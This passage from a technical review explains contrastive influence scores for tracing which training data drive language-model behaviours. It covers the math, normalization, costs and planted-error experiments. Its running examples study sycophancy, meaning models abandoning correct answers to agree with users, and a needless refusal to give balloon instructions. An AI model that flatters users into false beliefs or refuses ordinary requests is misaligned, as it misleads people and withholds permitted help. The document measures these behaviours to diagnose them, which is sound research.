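Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu stored a full sycophantic answer and a full normal answer to each question. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer and subtracted the normal answer's average from the sycophantic answer's. Over 64 questions, this margin was 0.25 when the model was instructed to be sycophantic and −0.15 when it was given the opposite instruction. A margin of 0.25 means the typical token of the sycophantic answer was about 28% more probable than that of the normal one.

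The researchers' margin scores text that they supplied, which may differ from what the model would write. In one test, they kept only part of the model's computation in its sycophantic state. This recovered 77% of the shift in the margin and about 91% of the shift in sycophancy in freely written answers, as scored by an AI judge. The margin is a reasonable but inexact stand-in for the behaviour.

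De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions with two options and subtracted the log-probability of the suggested false answer from that of the true one. Choosing between single letters removes nearly all differences in length and wording, but it introduces a preference for one position, since a model may assign "A" a higher probability whichever answer it labels. For every question, De Marez and colleagues averaged the margin over the two answer orders. If the preference adds 0.5 to the margin when the true answer is at A and subtracts 0.5 when it is at B, averaging removes it.

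A single answer letter is very different from a conversational reply, but the letter with the highest probability is usually the one the model writes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matched in at least 98.5% of cases, except in two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. That check doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering.

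### The difference of differences

A model can have a positive gap on the Great Wall question without being sycophantic, because it may have learned the myth as fact. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Measuring this requires also asking the question without the user's opinion.

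Write x_o for the prompt with the user's opinion and x_n for the neutral prompt. The measurement function is then

D = gap(x_o) − gap(x_n)

and it uses four log-probabilities, two completions under each of two prompts. To see what it removes, let a(y) be the log-probability of an answer under the neutral prompt and b(y) the amount the opinion adds to it:

gap(x_o) = [a(y+) − a(y−)] + [b(y+) − b(y−)]

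gap(x_n) = a(y+) − a(y−)

D = b(y+) − b(y−)

Subtracting the neutral gap removes the model's existing preference for either answer. Suppose the gap with the opinion is 1.5 on two questions. On the first, the neutral gap is −1.0, so the opinion raised the gap by 2.5 and reversed the model's answer. On the second, the neutral gap is 1.2, so the opinion added only 0.3 to a gap that already favored the wrong answer.

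Hassani and colleagues call D the belief push, and Yao and colleagues call it the push. De Marez and colleagues subtract the false answer from the true one, so their version has the opposite sign. The experiment with opposite instructions has the same form, where 0.25 − (−0.15) gives a shift of 0.40 per token. All four teams used these quantities to study behaviour or the model's internal workings. Applying D to training data is a further step, but the same algebra applies, so a training example's score for D is its score for the gap with the opinion minus its score for the neutral gap. Here are invented scores for the Great Wall question.

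| Training example | Gap with the opinion | Gap without it | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article debunking the myth | −1.8 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Chat in which an assistant gives in to a mistaken user | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The article affects the ordinary gap more than the chat does. D cancels nearly all of the article's effect and leaves the chat's. The cancellation is approximate because the same answer has somewhat different gradients after two different prompts.

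Subtracting the neutral prompt also addresses a concern Hassani and colleagues raise, that comparing two answers while the opinion stays in the prompt can mix agreement with the identity of the answer. If the sycophantic option were always labelled A, anything that favours A would look like sycophancy. They therefore also balanced the labels, so that the sycophantic option has each label in exactly half of their 8,234 items.

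D still contains the effect of mentioning an answer. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B."). It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. The controls of De Marez and colleagues gave social context, such as describing the user as a professor, but mentioned no answer. They changed the model's answer less than 1% of the time, compared with 17–55% when the prompt endorsed the false answer. This shows that social context alone has little effect, but it can't separate the effect of endorsing an answer from that of mentioning it. Using the bare mention as the neutral prompt would also remove the effect of mentioning from D.

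D discards the model's initial lead for the truth, which can be part of the explanation for its answer. The model changes its answer only when the push from the user's opinion exceeds that lead, so training data that increased the lead can prevent the change and still score near zero on D. De Marez and colleagues compared 56 models and found that instruction tuning improved robustness mainly by increasing this lead. The gap measured with the opinion in the prompt is the better target for explaining why the model gave a wrong answer in a particular case, while D suits the question of why the user's opinion affects the model's answer.

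The named property should also specify the exact form of pressure, because a single pair labelled "sycophancy" could miss that different forms of deference may arise at different stages of training. Yao and colleagues followed five families of models through training and found that every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt. Base models mostly did not give up a stated answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but this behaviour appeared after fine-tuning. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may not hold in other settings. Still, it suggests searching pretraining data for the origin of the first behaviour and fine-tuning data for the second.

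### Length and tokenization

Summed log-probabilities favour the shorter text. Suppose a refusal has 12 tokens averaging −1.2 and a set of instructions has 150 tokens averaging −0.5. The totals are −14.4 and −75, so the refusal scores 60.6 higher even though the instructions' tokens are more predictable on average. Dividing each total by its number of tokens changes the difference to −1.2 − (−0.5) = −0.7, which favours the instructions.

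Both numbers are correct, and they measure different things. The sum gives the log-odds of one exact string against the other. The per-token difference has no such meaning, and it also undoes some of the cancellation. Let c be an opening that the two completions share, and n+ and n− their lengths in tokens. In the sum, log p(c | x) cancels. After division, what remains is

(1/n+ − 1/n−) log p(c | x)

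If the completions are 12 and 150 tokens long, a training example that raises the log-probability of their shared opening by 1 raises the per-token gap by 0.077. This could easily exceed the effect of a relevant example on one token of the instructions, because that effect is divided by 150.

Nor does dividing by length make the comparison neutral. A tokenizer can split words of equal length differently, and Sindlinger and colleagues give the example of "only", which theirs splits into "on" and "ly", while "even" is a single token. Suppose a sentence has a total of −33 with either word, and contains 11 tokens with "only" and 10 with "even". The sum shows no preference. The averages are −3.0 and −3.3, so the sentence with "only" now looks better because of how the tokenizer cut up the word. (Sindlinger and colleagues describe the shift as favouring "even", but for equal totals the arithmetic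 goes the other way.)

Their results show how large such effects can be. One set of pairs tests words like "anymore" that need a negation, so the grammatical sentence ("I'm not playing anymore") is longer than the ungrammatical one ("I'm playing anymore"). Their largest model scored the grammatical sentence higher in 86% of pairs by the sum and 99% by the average. A second model, trained without sentences containing such constructions, did so in 54% by the sum and 91% by the average. Judged by the average, the second model appears to have learned the rule without those examples. The two scoring methods gave identical results for the two kinds of pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens.

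The best remedy is therefore to match the completions' lengths in tokens, using the model's own tokenizer. Summing and averaging over tokens then give the same ranking. Where the lengths can't match, one can collect pairs in which y+ is longer in half of them, so that the effects of length tend to cancel out. If neither is possible, both rankings are worth computing, because training examples near the top of only one may rank high because of length.

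### More than one alternative

A refusal has many alternatives, since the model could have helped briefly, helped at length, or asked what the user meant. There are three obvious ways to combine K alternatives y₁, …, y_K.

- Average: log p(y+) − (1/K) Σₖ log p(yₖ). Every alternative counts equally, however improbable it is.
- Log-sum-exp: log p(y+) − log Σₖ p(yₖ). This is the log-odds of y+ against the whole set of alternatives. In its gradient, each alternative has a weight equal to its share of the set's total probability.
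- Strongest rival: log p(y+) − maxₖ log p(yₖ). Only the most probable alternative counts. Yao and colleagues use this form, which they call the runner-up gap, to measure how firmly a model holds its answer.

Suppose y+ has a log-probability of −20 and three alternatives have −22, −23 and −30. Averaging the alternatives' log-probabilities gives a gap of 5, mostly because the third alternative is so improbable. Log-sum-exp gives a gap of 1.69 and weights the alternatives at 73%, 27% and 0.02%. Using only the most probable alternative gives a gap of 2.

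For long responses, log-probabilities often differ by tens, so log-sum-exp puts nearly all its weight on the most probable alternative. That alternative is often just the shortest, which brings back the length bias. Averaging the log-probabilities avoids this, but the result may depend mostly on texts the model would never write. Log-sum-exp is best for short answers, where it has a clear meaning. For long ones, it is sensible to match the alternatives in length and average their log-probabilities.

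The strongest rival is useful for explaining a particular error. Sindlinger and colleagues found that deleting data about Warsaw could lead the model to correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because Warsaw was no longer a distractor. The contrast between Prague and Warsaw would be the natural one for finding that data, while averaging over 30 cities would weaken that contrast. It is best to choose the rival once and keep it fixed, because switching between two nearly equal rivals would change the query gradient abruptly.

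Some behaviours have several alternatives. After "Are you sure?", a model that gives up answer B might switch to A, C or D. One could compare B with the log-sum-exp of those three letters. The set should contain only the kind of alternative being studied, because including everything else the model could write would restore the one-sided ranking.

Y+ can also be a set of completions. Adding the probabilities of many differently worded refusals makes the measurement reflect refusal more closely and depend less on any one string. Including both spellings of "I can't" does this on a very small scale.

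### When the completions come from different prompts

Sometimes no pairs exist. An analyst may have a folder of refusals and a folder of helpful answers, each to different prompts. A set-level contrast is the difference between the average query gradients of two such sets:

(1/m) Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ+ | xᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ ∇log p(yⱼ− | x′ⱼ)

where the first set has m completions and the second has n. *IF-GUIDE*'s contrast between toxic and safe text is of this type. If both sets contain one response to each of the same prompts, the expression is just the average gradient of the gaps. Once the prompts differ, several things stop cancelling. The softmax normaliser now comes from different contexts. A shared opening such as "I can" no longer drops out, because its probability depends on the prompt. The subject matter remains as well, since a refusal about fireworks and an answer about soup have little in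 common.

Averaging helps only if the two sets cover the same mix of subjects. Suppose the part of each gradient that depends on the subject varies randomly from prompt to prompt with a typical length of 10, and the difference due to refusing has a length of 1. With m prompts in each set, the subject part left after subtracting the two averages has a typical length of 10√(2/m). Each set needs 200 prompts to reduce this to 1, the same length as the difference due to refusing. If the subject part is the same for both completions of one prompt, subtracting the gradients of a single pair removes it entirely.

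If the subjects differ systematically, more data doesn't help. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a contrast between all refusals and all answers is largely a contrast between harmful and harmless subjects. Matching the subjects can reduce this problem. For some analyses, Habibi and colleagues used only harmful prompts. The model had refused half of these and answered the other half. The same selection would make a much better set-level contrast, though the refused prompts may still be more harmful than the answered ones.

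### Checklist

- Could another person sort responses by the property as written?
- Do the completions have the same format, tone and number of tokens?
- Does any single token have a far lower probability than the rest?
- Does the model ever write anything like each completion?
- For multiple-choice answers, does y+ appear equally often at every label?
- If the property is a reaction to something in the prompt, is there a matching prompt without it?
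- If the completions come from different prompts, do both sets cover the same subjects?

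## Computing the influence scores

With a pair of completions in hand, computing the scores takes six steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt followed by each completion, and add up the log-probabilities of the completion's tokens. Turn dropout off, since random noise that differs between the two runs would stop the shared opening from cancelling.
2. Subtract the total for y− from the total for y+. The result is the gap.
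3. Backpropagate from the gap to get the query gradient q. Backpropagating from each log-probability separately and subtracting the two gradients gives the same q.
4. Apply the inverse-curvature approximation to get v = H⁻¹q.
5. For every training example z, compute ∇L(z, θ) and take the score −vᵀ∇L(z, θ).
6. Sort the training examples by score.

Because H is symmetric, one can apply H⁻¹ once to the query gradient instead of to every training gradient. Most of the computation is in step 5, which processes the whole training set.

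### One query gradient or two

The subtraction can happen in step 3 or after step 5. Doing it after step 5 means carrying two query gradients through the computation, storing a list of scores for each completion, and subtracting one list from the other. Both methods give the same scores in exact arithmetic.

Subtracting early halves the number of query vectors to multiply with each training gradient. For a single pair this saves little, because computing the training gradients takes far more work than multiplying them by one extra vector. It saves more when an analyst averages over many pairs. Dai and colleagues combined 5,826 minimal pairs covering 15 grammatical phenomena into one query gradient per phenomenon, so they had 15 vectors per model to compare with the training data instead of 11,652. Coalson and colleagues also subtract their average safe gradient from their average toxic one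 in advance, which takes negligible computation.

Storing two lists lets researchers see whether an example raised y+ or lowered y−. A compromise that takes less computation is to rank the whole training set with the combined gradient, then compute the two parts for only the top few hundred examples.

Stored lists also need enough precision. The common 16-bit floating-point format can represent only multiples of 4 between 4,096 and 8,192. If an example scores 5,001 for the refusal and 4,999 for the instructions, both numbers round to 5,000 and the gap of 2 disappears. Storing the scores in 32 bits avoids this.

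### Why a difference of cosines is not the gap

Many attribution pipelines divide the dot product in step 5 by the lengths of both vectors and report the resulting cosine. One reason is that longer texts tend to have gradients of larger magnitude. Lam and colleagues normalize for this reason in translation, and *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) gives the same reason for why LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosines.

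To take curvature into account, these pipelines often split H⁻¹ into two equal factors, H^(−1/2), and apply one to each gradient. This is called whitening, and it makes the influence score an ordinary dot product. Write a and b for the whitened gradients of log p(y+ | x) and log p(y− | x), and t for the whitened training gradient with its sign reversed, so that positive scores still favour y+. The influence score for the gap is

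(a − b) · t

If the pipeline computes a cosine for each completion and then subtracts, the result is

(a/|a| − b/|b|) · t/|t|

Leaving aside the division by |t|, this is the influence on a different measurement function:

log p(y+ | x)/|a| − log p(y− | x)/|b|

where |a| and |b| stay fixed at their current values. It is a reweighted gap, in which the completion with the shorter gradient counts for more.

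This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the whitened query gradients are (10, 1) for y+ and (5, −1) for y−, and the two training examples are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1).

| Training example | Score for y+ | Score for y− | Gap score | Difference of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.014 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.296 |

The gap score ranks A first by a wide margin. The query gradients have lengths of about 10.05 and 5.10, so normalizing them gives (0.995, 0.100) and (0.981, −0.196). Their difference is (0.014, 0.296), which ranks B first. With the weight on log p(y+) scaled to 1, the reweighted gap is log p(y+) − 1.97 log p(y−), so an equal increase in both log-probabilities no longer cancels.

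The gap score is the right choice for finding data that changes the odds between the two responses, for instance when deciding what to delete. A changes these odds more than B does. The difference of cosines instead measures whether a training example's gradient aligns more closely with one completion's gradient than with the other's. A's score on this measure is close to zero because both completions' gradients point almost entirely along A's gradient. If y+ has the larger gradient only because it is a longer text, A's high gap score may be an artefact and B the more interesting example. However, normalizing also discounts A when its larger effect on y+ is real. Matching the completions' lengths when writing them is a more targeted remedy.

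Sindlinger and colleagues subtract cosines, while Lam and colleagues subtract the raw gradients and then take the cosine with the difference. For a single pair, dividing the combined query gradient by its length scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. When scores are averaged over several pairs, this division gives each pair equal weight, which prevents one pair with a very long gradient from dominating the average.

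An analyst who has already computed cosines can undo the reweighting without another pass over the training data. It is enough to know the two query lengths, since

(a − b) · t/|t| = |a| cos(a, t) − |b| cos(b, t)

For A, this is 10.05 × 0.995 − 5.10 × 0.981 = 5. This value still includes the division by the length of the training gradient.

### Normalizing the training gradients

Dividing by |t| scales an example's scores for both completions by the same factor, so the subtraction still works, but it changes how examples rank against each other. If we add a third training example, C = (3, −4), to the two above, its gap score of 7 is the highest of the three. Its length is 5, so normalization lowers its score to 1.4, below A at 5 and B at 2.

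*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced the attribution method TrackStar, normalizes because a few training examples with very long gradients otherwise appear near the top for many different queries. It also gives the result a useful interpretation, as the effect on the query for a fixed disturbance to the rest of what the model has learned. To see why, give an example extra weight ε. The parameters move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), and near a minimum the average training loss rises by about

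½ε² ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ) = ½ε²|t|²

If every example is allowed to raise the average loss by the same amount, ε must be proportional to 1/|t|. Multiplying the gap score by this ε gives the normalized score. Dai and colleagues use this score, which divides by the length of the training gradient, |t|, but not by the length of the query gradient, so it still reflects their contrastive measurement function.

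The 2022 survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes an alternative called RelatIF, which divides the influence score by the length of the parameter change, |H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)|. It also cautions that gradient length is still important because it has a large effect on training, although existing estimators tend to exaggerate that effect.

Normalization can also favour very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues used models trained on Wikipedia to look for the data behind facts such as a country's capital. Among the top ten results, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalization, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text. The unnormalized score is closer to the effect of deleting an example, since deletion removes the example's whole influence. The normalized ranking is better for reading examples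 by hand when the same few outliers keep appearing in the unnormalized one.

### Comparing losses instead of gradients

Ladhak and colleagues avoid computing training gradients altogether. Their method, Contrastive Error Attribution, starts with a set of mistaken outputs and human corrections. It makes two copies of the model and takes a few gradient steps on each, training one copy to produce the corrected outputs and the other to produce the mistaken ones. The score of a training example is its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second:

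S(z) = L(z, θ_corrected) − L(z, θ_mistaken)

In the balloon case, the refusal is the mistake. Suppose a training example of needless refusal starts with a loss of 1.50. The loss rises to 1.56 in a copy of the model trained on the instructions and falls to 1.44 in a copy trained on the refusal, so the example's score is 1.56 − 1.44 = 0.12. If the loss on a guide to party decorations falls from 2.00 to 1.97 in both copies, the guide's score is 0.

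The connection with the influence formula is clearest for one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. Write y_c for the corrected output and y_m for the mistaken one. Then

θ_corrected = θ + η∇log p(y_c | x)

θ_mistaken = θ + η∇log p(y_m | x)

For a small step, the change in a training example's loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the parameters, so

S(z) ≈ ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ(θ_corrected − θ_mistaken)

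= −η[∇log p(y_m | x) − ∇log p(y_c | x)]ᵀ∇L(z, θ)

This is η times the influence score for the gap, with the mistaken output as y+, the corrected output as y−, and the identity matrix in place of H. A positive score marks a suspected cause of the mistake. If the training code averages the loss over tokens, as many libraries do, the score corresponds to the per-token gap instead.

This result depends on the optimizer. Adam's first step moves almost every parameter by the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. Two Adam steps therefore don't subtract the two gradients in proportion to their sizes, which is a version of the problem with cosines.

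Larger steps weaken the link to the formula, but the score still identifies training examples that the model predicts worse after learning the corrections than after learning the mistakes. Ladhak and colleagues present the loss differences as more exact than gradient products. The loss differences do capture how the losses change along the chosen steps, but those steps train on a handful of outputs without anything to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. The loss differences therefore do not necessarily predict the effects of retraining any better than gradient products do.

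In practice the steps are small. To detect summarization errors they had planted in the training data, Ladhak and colleagues used five mistaken outputs and took three steps with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Taking 20 steps, or using a learning rate 20 times higher, made detection slightly worse. The choice of starting checkpoint mattered more. The mistaken outputs came from the final model, but the steps started from an early checkpoint. In one test, the early checkpoint scored 86 on a precision-recall measure and the final one scored 77. By the end of training, a model may have fitted the bad examples so closely that the steps hardly change their losses. But scores from an early checkpoint describe that checkpoint's preferences, which could differ from those of the model that made the mistakes.

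Ladhak and colleagues say their method is faster than gradient products because each training example needs only a forward pass. It needs two, one under each copy. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a training gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. The method therefore saves about a third of the computation for one question and avoids storing gradients. The advantage disappears with several questions, because every new set of mistakes requires two new passes over the training data, whereas stored gradients can be reused.

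*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single completion. The method takes ten steps that make the text more likely in one copy of the model and ten that make it less likely in another, then compares each training example's loss under the two copies. This works because the influence formula is symmetric, so the effect of training example z on a text resembles the effect of the text on z. The method also divides each parameter's update by an estimate of its curvature, which Contrastive Error Attribution does not do. In the paper's tests, using both directions worked better than using either alone.

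Their final score is the absolute change in loss, which cannot distinguish examples that support the text from those that oppose it. A contrast needs the sign. One could keep it by moving one copy of the model along v = H⁻¹q and the other against it, with q the gradient of the gap:

I_gap(z) ≈ [L(z, θ − δv) − L(z, θ + δv)] / 2δ

for a small step size δ. This combines the curvature correction with the speed of forward passes, though δ has to be large enough for the difference in loss to exceed rounding error.

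### Which parameters to include

Pipelines often compute gradients for only some of the model's parameters. The score then estimates how the gap would change if the other parameters stayed fixed.

Lam and colleagues found that the choice of layer had a large effect in a translation model. They paired the English translation "Volkswagen gets off lightly" with unrelated German sentences. The gradients of these mismatched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.428 with the gradient of the original pair in the output layer, but only 0.004 in the embeddings of the German words. The output-layer gradients therefore depended mainly on the English words.

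In the output layer, a token's logit is the dot product of its row in the output matrix, w_v, with the model's final internal state, h. For a minimal pair that differs only in its last word, the gradient of ℓ_a − ℓ_b is therefore h for row a, −h for row b, and zero for every other row. Contrasting "themselves" with "herself" in this layer is close to a keyword search, and mostly finds training sentences that contain one of those words in a similar context. The other layers are more likely to reveal data from which the model learned agreement in general.

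*Influcoder* (2026) excludes the output layer and the word embeddings because they are noisy. Sindlinger and colleagues also leave both out when fitting K-FAC. *Influcoder* uses only the parameters of LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model so that fine-tuning takes fewer resources. If only the adapters were trained, these include every parameter the fine-tuning data could have changed. This choice is harder to justify for pretraining data, because the adapters did not exist during pretraining.

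The contrast may make the scores less sensitive to the choice of parameters. With the best one-sided target, Lam and colleagues found planted errors with a precision of 0.93 using the source embeddings and 0.53 using all parameters. Subtracting the gradient of a corrected translation raised these to 1.0 and about 0.99. The errors were simple substitutions such as "January" for "August", so the result may not extend to behaviours like refusal.

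The parts of the model to include don't have to be chosen in advance. *Select or Project?* (2026) points out that storing a separate dot product for each part makes it possible to reconstruct the score for any combination of parts. For the gap score, this only requires adding the dot products. If an example scores 2.0 overall and 1.9 of that comes from the output layer, its influence is probably about particular words.

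### Curvature and compression

Sindlinger and colleagues compared several approximations using contrastive scores. K-FAC and EK-FAC produced nearly the same rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, so EK-FAC's extra pass over the training data made little difference. The average precision among the top ten results ranged only from 52.7% to 56.1% across two damping values and three ways of applying the curvature. Ignoring curvature entirely did consistently worse than K-FAC.

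TrackStar estimates curvature partly from the query gradients themselves. Of the 65,000 gradient components, it weakens about 1,000 that are strong across the queries, such as those produced by a shared question template. Contrasting two completions already removes much of a template's effect. If all the pairs test the same property, the direction that separates y+ from y− is also common to all the queries, and TrackStar could weaken that too. The risk is smaller when every pair tests a different fact. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC was better for grammar and TrackStar for facts, which would fit this explanation, though they did not test it.

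Storing a full gradient for every training example is impractical, so pipelines also compress. Random projection multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix Φ, leaving perhaps 65,000 numbers. Dot products survive approximately. With a dense random matrix and k numbers, the typical error is about 1/√k times the product of the two vectors' lengths, or 0.4% for k = 65,000. Random projection suits contrasts because it is linear:

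Φa − Φb = Φ(a − b)

The error therefore depends on the length of the difference, however long the two original gradients are.

Query batching, which processes many queries in one pass over the training data, compresses differently. To fit the queries in memory, it replaces each query's gradient in each layer with a low-rank matrix that keeps only the strongest directions. It chooses those directions separately for each gradient, so the errors may not cancel when the gradients are subtracted. Suppose two query gradients each have a length of 10 and their difference has a length of 1. A 5% error in each gradient has a length of 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, their combined length is about 0.7, or 70% of the difference. Subtracting the gradients first and compressing the result avoids this amplification.

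*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* introduced query batching and reported only a small error. For contrastive scores, Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 between query batching with rank-32 matrices and their methods based on random projection. Two ways of combining K-FAC with random projection correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.97. The amplified error is one possible reason for the disagreement, but the test doesn't establish which scores are inaccurate, because it used only 16 pairs per phenomenon and none of the methods was an exact reference. Query batching was never the most precise method, but it trailed the best by at most 6 percentage points. When only a small number of pairs are important, recomputing the scores of their top examples without compression is worthwhile.

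### Reported costs

Coalson and colleagues report that scoring one billion training tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on an H100 GPU. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 145,000 hours. Batching and half-precision arithmetic made scoring about 2.5 times faster, and using the smaller Pythia-160M as a stand-in reduced the time to 7.5 hours. The stand-in worked nearly as well for reducing toxicity in larger models. It is riskier for explaining a single response, because a smaller model may not prefer y+. Computing the gap under both models is a quick way to check.

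Scoring only part of the data also reduces computation. Sindlinger and colleagues sampled five million sentences from their corpus, and still estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours. Storage can also be a constraint. A compressed gradient of 65,000 16-bit numbers takes 130 kilobytes, so five million of them take 650 gigabytes. The stored gradients can be reused for any number of new pairs, each of which needs only its own query gradient and a round of dot products.

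## Experiments on whether the contrast finds the right data

To test an attribution method, researchers need a dataset where they already know which training examples caused the behaviour. They can plant errors in the training data and check whether the ranking finds them, or they can delete a kind of data, retrain, and confirm that the behaviour goes away. The two earliest tests described here, both from 2022, used errors planted in the training data of translation and summarization models that are tiny by current standards. Later work looked at toxic text, and at grammar and facts in models trained from scratch.

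### Planted translation errors

Lam and colleagues corrupted the training data of a German–English translation model with four wrong translations. "August" became "January", "Oktober" became "December", "Deutschland" became "Italy" and "Türkei" became "New Zealand". They made each substitution in about 60% of the sentences that contained the German word, which produced 925 to 7,417 errors of each kind. They used the model's translations of 8 to 30 test sentences per error as queries and scored the training examples with a cosine version of TracIn.

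Here y+ is the faulty translation, and the ideal y− is the same translation with only the wrong word corrected. The table gives the precision in the top 1% of the ranking, which is the share of those examples that were planted errors, averaged over the four kinds of error. A random ranking would have a precision of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, because the researchers scored only a subset of the data in which the relevant words were common.

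| Query | Source-word embeddings | Output layer | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty translation alone | 0.846 | 0.720 | 0.503 |
| Corrected translation alone | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
| Faulty translation, wrong word only | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.862 |
| Corrected translation, right word only | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.924 |
| Faulty minus independent translation | 0.930 | 0.856 | 0.584 |
| Faulty minus corrected translation | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.987 |

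For queries that use only the corrected translation, the ranking is reversed, so the suspect training examples are the ones with the most negative scores. These examples make the correct translation less likely.

With all parameters included, only about half the examples returned by a search on either translation alone are planted errors, while the subtraction returns an almost perfect list. The two "word only" rows use a simpler method, which masks the query so that only the disputed word contributes to the gradient. Masking the faulty translation raises precision from 0.503 to 0.862, about three quarters of the gain from subtracting. This makes sense for a minimal pair, since the subtraction mostly removes the gradient of the words that the two translations share, and a mask removes those as well. Someone who can identify the wrong word without knowing the right one could therefore still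 get fairly good results. A mask is less useful when the property is spread over the whole response, because there is no single word to keep.

Precision depended heavily on the quality of y−. When Lam and colleagues replaced the corrected translation with an independent human translation of the same sentence, precision with all parameters was only 0.584, not much better than with the faulty translation alone. This supports the earlier concern about ready-made reference answers, which differ from the model's response in much more than the error.

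The contrast added less with the source-word embeddings, where a one-sided target already did well. In the encoder, the part of the model that reads the German sentence, the contrast raised precision from 0.485 to 0.985, similar to the result for the full model. In the embeddings of the English words, precision rose only from 0.334 to 0.458. These embeddings represent the English words the model has already written and probably carry little information about which German word it is translating, so the subtraction had little to isolate.

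A second model used a single matrix for both sets of embeddings and the output layer, similar to the sharing in many language models. When all parameters were used, the contrast raised precision from 0.502 to 0.691, a much smaller gain than in the first model. Lam and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is a reason not to treat 0.987 as typical.

In one of their experiments, the contrast did worse than using the faulty output alone. They added 176,004 German sentences to the training data, each paired with an exact copy of itself rather than a translation, and the model began to copy some of its test sentences. For 40 of these, they compared the copied output with the reference translation.

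| Query | Source-word embeddings | Encoder | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied output alone | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| Copied output minus reference translation | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.949 |

These are precisions in the top 10%, where a random order would score 0.37. The copied output alone does so well because every one of its words is an instance of the error, so there is nothing irrelevant to remove. The reference is in a different language from the copy, so their gradients probably have little in common, and in that case subtracting one from the other adds more irrelevant content than it removes. The search often found copied examples that shared no vocabulary with the query, so it was not simply matching words.

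Lam and colleagues wanted to delete the errors they found, but the ranking gave them no clear cutoff. The highest contrastive score varied a lot between queries about the same error, with a standard deviation of 19% to 36% of the mean when they used the source-word embeddings. Cutting the list at its largest drop in score would have removed fewer than five examples on average, although hundreds or thousands had been planted. Their results therefore measure retrieval and don't show whether deleting the top examples would have repaired the translations.

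### Swapped names in summaries

Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries, and later retrained the model. They chose four pairs of places. When an article and its summary both mentioned England, for instance, they changed England to China in the summary with a probability of one half. The other swaps were Wales to Scotland, Australia to France and London to Belfast, and each affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the training data.

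After fine-tuning BART-base on this data, the researchers collected five of its faulty summaries for each swap and corrected the place name in each. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision down the ranked list until every planted summary has appeared. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of planted summaries in the data. Averaged over the four swaps, their method, Contrastive Error Attribution, scored 93.15, compared with 12.91 for BM25, 3.21 for TracIn and 0.77 for a random order.

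The contrast may not account for all of the jump from 3 to 93, because Contrastive Error Attribution also uses the loss differences described earlier in place of gradient products and passes the results to a classifier. The classifier is a separate language model trained to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring training examples from the 500 lowest, and its output becomes the final score.

An ablation on the London–Belfast swap helps to divide the credit.

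| Version | Contrast | Loss differences | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | yes | yes | yes | 96.40 |
| Classifier removed | yes | yes | no | 86.47 |
| Classifier and contrast removed | no | yes | no | 17.72 |
| TracIn | no | no | no | 2.05 |
| TracIn with contrast and classifier | yes | no | yes | 86.83 |

The paper labels the third row only as the removal of the contrast and reports a loss of almost 80 points relative to the complete method. However, the text also discusses a version that uses gradient steps with neither the classifier nor the contrast, and no other row fits that description. The fair comparison for the contrast is therefore 86.47 against 17.72, a gain of 69 points. The classifier adds another 10. Loss differences without a contrast score 16 points more than TracIn, and they add 10 points once the contrast and classifier are in place. The contrast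 therefore accounts for most of the improvement, though less than the paper's wording suggests.

The table has no result for TracIn with the contrast but without the classifier, which is the version closest to the gap's influence score. The paper's TracIn formula also uses raw dot products, so a few training examples with very long gradients may have lowered the baseline's performance.

The classifier's contribution to the score varies between swaps. On Wales–Scotland, the complete method scored 90.32, compared with about 68.6 without the classifier, a difference of more than 20 points. The classifier classifies training examples by whether they resemble those that scored high. This is useful for cleaning a dataset, but the result is no longer an estimate of influence.

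A second measure, the AUROC, makes the contrast look much less important. On London–Belfast it was 92.7% without the contrast and classifier and 99.0% with the contrast. The two measures differ because planted errors are rare. Only 1,234 of the roughly 200,000 summaries in the dataset contain this swap. An AUROC of 92.7% means an average of nearly 15,000 ordinary summaries rank above each planted one. With the contrast, the average falls to about 2,000, and a few planted summaries that rank very low probably account for most of that. Ranking the right data well above average is much easier than getting it into the part of the list that a person will read.

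#### Retraining on cleaned data

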